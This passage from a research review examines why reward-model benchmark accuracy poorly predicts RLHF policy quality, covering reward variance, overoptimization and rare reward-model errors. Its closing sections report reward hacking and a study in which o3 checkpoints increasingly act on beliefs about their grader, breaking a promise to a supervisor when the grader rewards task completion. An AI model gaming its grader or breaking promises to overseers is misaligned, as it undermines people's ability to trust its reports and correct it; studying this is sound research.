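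The actual best-of-16 correlation, 0.71, is at least as high as predicted, so restriction of range alone can explain why it fell. For PPO, the actual correlation, −0.26, is well below the predicted 0.50, which lies just outside the 95% interval. A curve that rises steeply and then flattens fits this result better than a straight line does.

Random variation between training runs could hide any small differences that remain. Two of the nine reward models have the same listed base model, training data, learning rate and number of epochs, but their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. That gap of 0.8 points is two thirds of the range across all nine. If repeated runs usually differ by this much, no benchmark could predict the order of these policies. The −0.26 therefore suggests that choosing a better reward model made little measurable difference once the reward model was good enough, not that a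 higher score leads to a worse policy.

Malik and colleagues may also have made the policies look more alike by reporting the best intermediate version of each one across a variety of training settings. A policy that reached a score of 60 and then collapsed would look the same as one that stayed at 60. This method would partly hide the collapse that Lai and colleagues observed with one of two equally accurate reward models.

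### Reward models from a different lineage

The five remaining reward models had high RewardBench 2 scores but produced worse policies. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, and the other two were trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. The table includes only reward models trained for one epoch at the same learning rate, so the rows differ only in starting model and data. Where it gives two figures, two reward models share a description.

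| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0, 58.9 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6, 72.1 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

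With the same data, starting the reward model from Llama instead of Tulu raised its benchmark score but lowered the PPO result by 3 to 6 points. Using only Skywork's data gave a result 1 to 2 points lower than using only Tulu's. The effect of the starting model is much larger than the 0.8-point gap between the two similar runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It also persisted when the researchers reduced the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

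Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench 2 score produced a PPO policy that scored 54.5, only 0.4 points above the starting policy. A developer who chose it for PPO would have missed most of the best available gain of 6.6 points. For best-of-16 sampling, the same reward model was the best choice.

The best-of-16 results also show that the Llama-based reward models could judge the starting policy's answers, since they were better than the Tulu-based ones at picking among them. PPO started from the same policy, so the problem probably arose later, as training changed the policy's answers.

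Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor answers written by their own base model or its relatives. A Llama-based reward model might therefore pull a Tulu policy toward a style that doesn't suit it, but they didn't test whether this caused the lower scores. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are also closely related, since both were built from the same base model. Less closely related models might show a larger effect, but Malik and colleagues compared only reward models that split text into tokens the same way the policy does.

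A reward model with closer lineage to the policy doesn't always produce a better policy. In the PPE experiment, which trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, InternLM2-7B-Reward produced a better policy than Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, even though the Skywork model is much more closely related to the policy. That experiment used DPO on answers generated in advance, so lineage may matter mainly when the policy keeps generating new answers during training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model. Their results support this for PPO, but they come from a single starting policy.

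### Results on newer policies

In more recent experiments, benchmark accuracy was also a poor guide to training results. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies (two from Llama 3.2, one from OLMo 2 and one from Qwen3) with each of 13 reward models. They used RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute, and averaged three runs for each combination, which reduces the effect of chance. They treated scores from ArmoRM, which was not among the 13, as the true reward.

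The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4 for all four policies, and in some settings it was negative. A narrow range of scores is a less likely explanation here than in the PPE experiment, because the 13 reward models had widely varying RewardBench 2 scores. Noisy labels and unfamiliar prompts can't explain the low correlations, because the researchers also measured accuracy on the training prompts, using labels from the same standard that later scored the policies.

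Lineage might explain some of this, since a reward model could share a family with at most two of the four policies, so at least half of the combinations mixed families. The sample of thirteen is also small, so a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. But Shang and colleagues found similar patterns when they used accuracy on RewardBench 2, other prompts, another reward model as the standard, or a GPT model to judge the policies' answers. A version of accuracy that takes the starting policy into account usually predicted better, though its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

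These policies are small, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, reports a similar result with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always produce policies with better Arena-Hard scores, and how easily a reward model could be exploited mattered more. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length was much more stable, and the policy scored about 3% higher on a maths competition test. The choice of reward model changed results on coding tests by less than 1%.

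In that work, the largest reward model produced the best chat results, while in the PPE experiment the largest produced the worst. The experiments used different training methods, reward models and policies, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that size is not a reliable substitute for testing a reward model in training.

### What counts as a better policy

A benchmark can predict a policy's score without predicting whether the policy does what people want, because the score depends on how each experiment measures quality. Wen, Shang and their colleagues used another reward model as their measure, so a policy counted as better if that model scored it higher, even if the higher score came from long answers or confident mistakes. Such experiments can show how errors in a reward model affect training, but they can't test whether the measure of quality reflects human intent.

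The RewardBench 2 experiments measured policies mainly by tests with checkable answers. Such tests leave out much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as the hint that the algebra student wanted. The choice of tests could also explain why the PPO results leveled off. Two policies that solve the same number of problems might differ in tone, clarity or willingness to ask what the user meant, but those differences would barely affect the nine-test average.

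The Arena votes come closest to measuring intent, but they are the same kind of evidence as the human-preference half of PPE, which predicted them best. Both come from the same website, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from the pool of conversations that supplied PPE's votes. If voters on that site favor a certain style, a reward model that also rewards that style will score high on PPE and train a policy that wins votes.

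When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations for human-preference accuracy fell slightly, while those for correctness did not change. The small drop suggests that style accounts for only part of the relationship, although the adjustment may not capture everything about style that sways voters.

Researchers could measure intent more directly by asking people to write down what they want before they see any answers, then having them judge whether each policy's answer provided it. *EnGRICH* (2026) already describes the rest of the design. Each run uses a different reward model but the same prompts, starting policy, training settings and generation budget. The evaluators that score the finished policies are independent of the reward models.

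However, that comparison has only four runs, and a benchmark with no predictive value would put four policies in the right order one time in 24. The personalized test by Ma and colleagues had only six reward models. If the true correlation were about 0.5, researchers would need about 50 reward models, each with its own trained policy, to narrow the 95% interval to about 0.27 to 0.68. They would also need enough judgments per policy to detect small differences. In the PPE experiment, the gap between the best and worst policies was equivalent to a head-to-head preference of 56% to 44%. Detecting a preference of that size with 80% probability takes about 540 votes, but the experiment collected an average of 190 for each pair of policies.

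## Why equally accurate reward models train unequal policies

Poorer rationales may partly explain why RRM-32B trained a worse policy than Qwen3-14B, which had almost the same accuracy. But accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores two answers, how it scores answers outside the benchmark, or what a policy learns about its reward model during training.

### Order without spacing

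Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the policy gives each a probability of one third. Model A scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so it ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, so it ranks two pairs correctly but puts the worst answer above the middle one.

PPO and its relatives are policy-gradient methods, which change the policy in small steps that raise the expected score. In the simplest case, each answer y has one adjustable number, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities π(y). One step changes each logit by

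step size × π(y) × (r(y) − average score)

A training step of size 1 under model A raises the best answer's logit by 0.0033 and lowers the worst answer's by the same amount. Under model B, the same step raises the best answer's logit by 0.167 and lowers the middling answer's by the same amount. The true reward rises by about 0.0011 under A and about 0.028 under B, which is about 25 times as much.

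Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training can be slow however accurate the reward model is. Their analysis centers on reward variance, which they calculate over the answers the policy writes to a prompt:

V = average of (r(y) − average score)²

V is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn at random from the policy. It is 0.00007 for model A and 0.17 for model B.

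Their first theorem gives a minimum training time for raising the expected reward by a fixed amount. This minimum grows in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward model's score under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum is 10 times longer. The minimum applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. When V is small, the gradient and higher derivatives are also small, so the policy can't quickly reach a region where progress is faster.

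The second theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise, and a very inaccurate one under which it rises much faster. The inaccurate model gives a high score to one good answer and can put all the others in the wrong order. With n possible answers, it may rank no more than 2/n of the pairs correctly. Model B is an example with n = 3.

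According to the third theorem, which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy. If a reward model gives a high score only to an answer the policy almost never writes, the policy's usual answers all score about the same, so V is close to zero. This may be one source of the lineage effect in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

The second and third theorems assume a separate logit for every answer, and all three assume exact gradients and very small steps. They don't imply that accurate reward models train policies poorly, only that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. In best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. If the policy in the example writes two answers, the one that model A picks has an average true reward of 0.72, compared with 0.61 for model B.

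### What rescaling repairs

Model B's advantage in the example comes entirely from the scale of the scores. If we multiply each model A score's distance from the average by 50, the scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, which are the true rewards. V is then the same for both models, and the first step with A raises the true reward by 0.056, twice as much as the first step with B.

Standard training often removes such differences. Developers commonly normalize reward models to the same scale. The widely used Adam optimizer also adapts its steps to the size of the gradients, so multiplying all the rewards by a constant probably has little effect, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). But scale matters when there is a KL penalty. With β = 0.05, the ideal policy gives the three answers probabilities of 40%, 33% and 27% under the original model A, but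 gives the best answer more than 99.9% of the time under the rescaled version.

A single scaling factor also can't correct a reward model whose scores are well spread on some prompts and bunched on others. Suppose a model scores three chat answers at 1, 0.5 and 0 but three coding answers at 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. It may be perfectly accurate on both prompts, but the policy's first update on the coding prompt is 50 times weaker, whatever the factor. Some algorithms, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), normalize scores within each prompt, which would solve this problem, but doing so also magnifies small score differences between equally good answers.

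Razin and colleagues also point out that, in practice, developers estimate the gradient from a sample of answers, so when the true gradient is small, the estimate may be mostly noise. Increasing the rewards increases the noise too. In the researchers' preliminary experiments, rescaling the rewards didn't change the overall pattern of results.

### Reward variance in experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small policy, Pythia-2.8B, with six reward models and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five of the reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made the sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

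| Share of training prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83, with accuracy on the policy's answers at −0.28, and with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers at −0.51.

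These correlations don't show that variance predicts the gain better than accuracy does among ordinary reward models. Across the five models that weren't artificially compressed, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers correlate at 0.999, so each would predict the gain about equally well. The gap between their correlations with the gain comes from the sixth model, which the researchers built to have high accuracy and low variance.

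The experiment shows more clearly that benchmarks built from other models' answers can mislead. The reward model trained without any of the policy's answers was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback but the least accurate on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, where the score rises without real improvement.

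They also trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model depended on the policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score gave rewards with the highest variance for every policy, and training with it increased the reward it assigned the most. Because it was inaccurate, the true reward didn't rise as much.

### Answers outside the benchmark

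As training changes a policy, it starts to write answers unlike those in the benchmark. Gao and colleagues measured the resulting over-optimization in 2022, using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, from which smaller reward models learned. The researchers then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

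best-of-N: d × (s − c × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (s − c × log d)

Here s sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and c sets how quickly the gains wear off. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

Two hypothetical reward models with s = 1 but different values of c give similar results when there are few candidates and very different results when there are many.

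| Candidates per prompt | Gold gain if c = 0.25 | Gold gain if c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

In the reinforcement learning runs, the same s fitted reward models of every size. Only c varied, and it was lower for larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model, though a curve with the best-of-N shape fits about equally well.

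### Noise and the accuracy formula

Over-optimization is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In its simplest form, regressional Goodhart, the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, so choosing the highest-scoring answer partly selects for high noise.

Wen and colleagues worked out what accuracy would reveal if this were the only problem. They assumed that true rewards and noise both follow normal distributions centered on zero, with variances σ_r² and σ_z². If a policy's average score rises by some amount, the share of that rise that is real is

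real share = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_z²)

Accuracy depends on the same two variances. The researchers solved the relationship numerically, but a standard result for normal variables gives an exact formula:

real share = cos²(π × accuracy)

Here π is the number 3.14159…, not the policy.

| Accuracy | Share of the score gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 98% |

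The assumptions imply that equally accurate reward models turn the same share of a score gain into true reward, and that true reward never falls as the score rises. Neither was true in the best-of-N experiments, where Wen and colleagues found outliers far from the predicted curve and reward models of similar accuracy that over-optimized to different degrees. True reward hardly fell as optimization increased when it was measured by a reward model trained on clean labels, but it fell noticeably with almost every substitute reward model when the measuring model was trained with 15% of its labels reversed.

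### Rare errors

A fall in true reward requires a different kind of noise or another problem. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, where optimization pushes the policy outside the range where the reward model's rules of thumb work. For example, answers may get better with length throughout the training data but stop improving beyond some length.

An error can barely lower a reward model's benchmark score and still ruin a policy trained on it. Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to a worthless kind of answer that the starting policy writes once in 1,000 attempts. Only about 0.2% of random pairs of the policy's answers include one, so the error lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Best-of-16 sampling would pick such an answer on 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 on 63%. Reinforcement learning could make such answers more common until the policy wrote little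 else. Even limiting the KL divergence from the starting policy to 1 nat would allow the policy to write them up to 22% of the time.

Regret is the difference in true reward between the best available policy and the one a developer gets. Fluri and others (2024) state the general problem in their paper's title, "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a related result by Zhu and others (2023), who showed that a policy trained on the reward model that best fits the comparisons can fail, while one trained on deliberately pessimistic reward estimates succeeds if the data cover the relevant answers well enough.

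If drifting from the starting policy is part of the problem, benchmark accuracy should predict results better when the policy stays closer to where it started. Wen and colleagues found some evidence of this with PPO. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.48 without a KL penalty and 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05. However, the most accurate reward model was less likely to produce one of the best policies with the penalty than without it.

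How far developers can safely optimize also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit.

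To test the role of data, researchers trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then used them for best-of-N selection. The highest true reward rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the trend continued, another 500-fold increase in data would add only about three quarters as much as the first. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted the results almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that gains slow as data grows.

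Both this experiment and Gao's use another model's score as the "true" reward, so neither tests what happens when labels differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this omission their main limitation.

### Policies that aim at the grader

The 2022 experiments also left out policies that deliberately exploit their reward models, because Gao and colleagues thought the models of the time were too weak to do so. Some newer models reason openly about how they will be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model, a test or a monitor. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model can behave exactly like one that follows the users' intent.

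To tell them apart, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader by training each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first set, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. In the second, the preferences are reversed. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favor is 50 percentage points. The documents give users and the grader opposite preferences, so the model can't be following the grader just because it assumes users agree.

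The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

A second experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for the task.

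| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

These results provide little direct evidence about learned reward models. The grader in the documents was a fictional automated system for scoring code, and the study didn't compare policies trained with different reward models. The documents also described what the grader rewarded, so the experiment doesn't show that a policy can discover a reward model's quirks by itself. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained on documents about reward models' preferences behaved in line with those preferences. That experiment shows that beliefs about reward models can affect behavior, but not that ordinary RLHF produces those beliefs.

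The trend also comes from a single training run, and the method isn't fully reliable. When the researchers tested it on a model they had trained to please users, its results had the model slightly favoring the grader in three of four tests. They blame that model's training rather than the measurement.

If policies do learn their reward models' preferences, the kind of errors a reward model makes could matter as much as how many it makes. Suppose two reward models are equally accurate, but one errs by favoring confident answers and the other errs at random. A policy trained with the first could learn to sound confident even on new prompts, whereas random errors have no pattern to generalize. Nobody has yet shown this with the contrastive method.

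### Measures to report beside accuracy

Reward variance is easy to measure because it requires only the policy's answers and the reward model's scores, with no labels. But high variance isn't always good, because a reward model can spread its scores widely and still rank answers in the wrong order. It can also give different scores to equally good answers, which the Ties domain of RewardBench 2 penalizes. In the experiment with six reward models, the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the gain in true reward, compared with 0.83 for variance alone.

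Another option is to check whether the gaps between scores match the strength of people's preferences. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Pearson distance correlation, which compares the sizes of the true and predicted gaps and ignores their direction. Over the three pairs in the opening example, it is 1 for model A and −0.5 for model B. It therefore favors A, while reward variance favors B. The two measures can disagree because the correlation ignores the overall scale of the scores. Real datasets don't contain the true gaps, so researchers have to estimate them from noisy signals such as annotator agreement and response times.

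Calibration is less promising. A reward model is well calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% chance of winning do win about 80% of the time. Wen and colleagues found that calibration error correlated with policy quality at only 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

Testing several answers per prompt predicted policy quality slightly better than testing two. If the policy itself writes the answers, the test can also measure accuracy and variance together. It would still miss most rare errors. To have a 95% chance of including an answer that the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts, developers would need about 3,000 answers to the same prompt. Sampling the policy again during training is more practical, because answers that exploit the reward model's errors will no longer be rare once the policy has learned to write them. Gao and colleagues recommend collecting fresh human feedback at intervals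 and training a new reward model on it.
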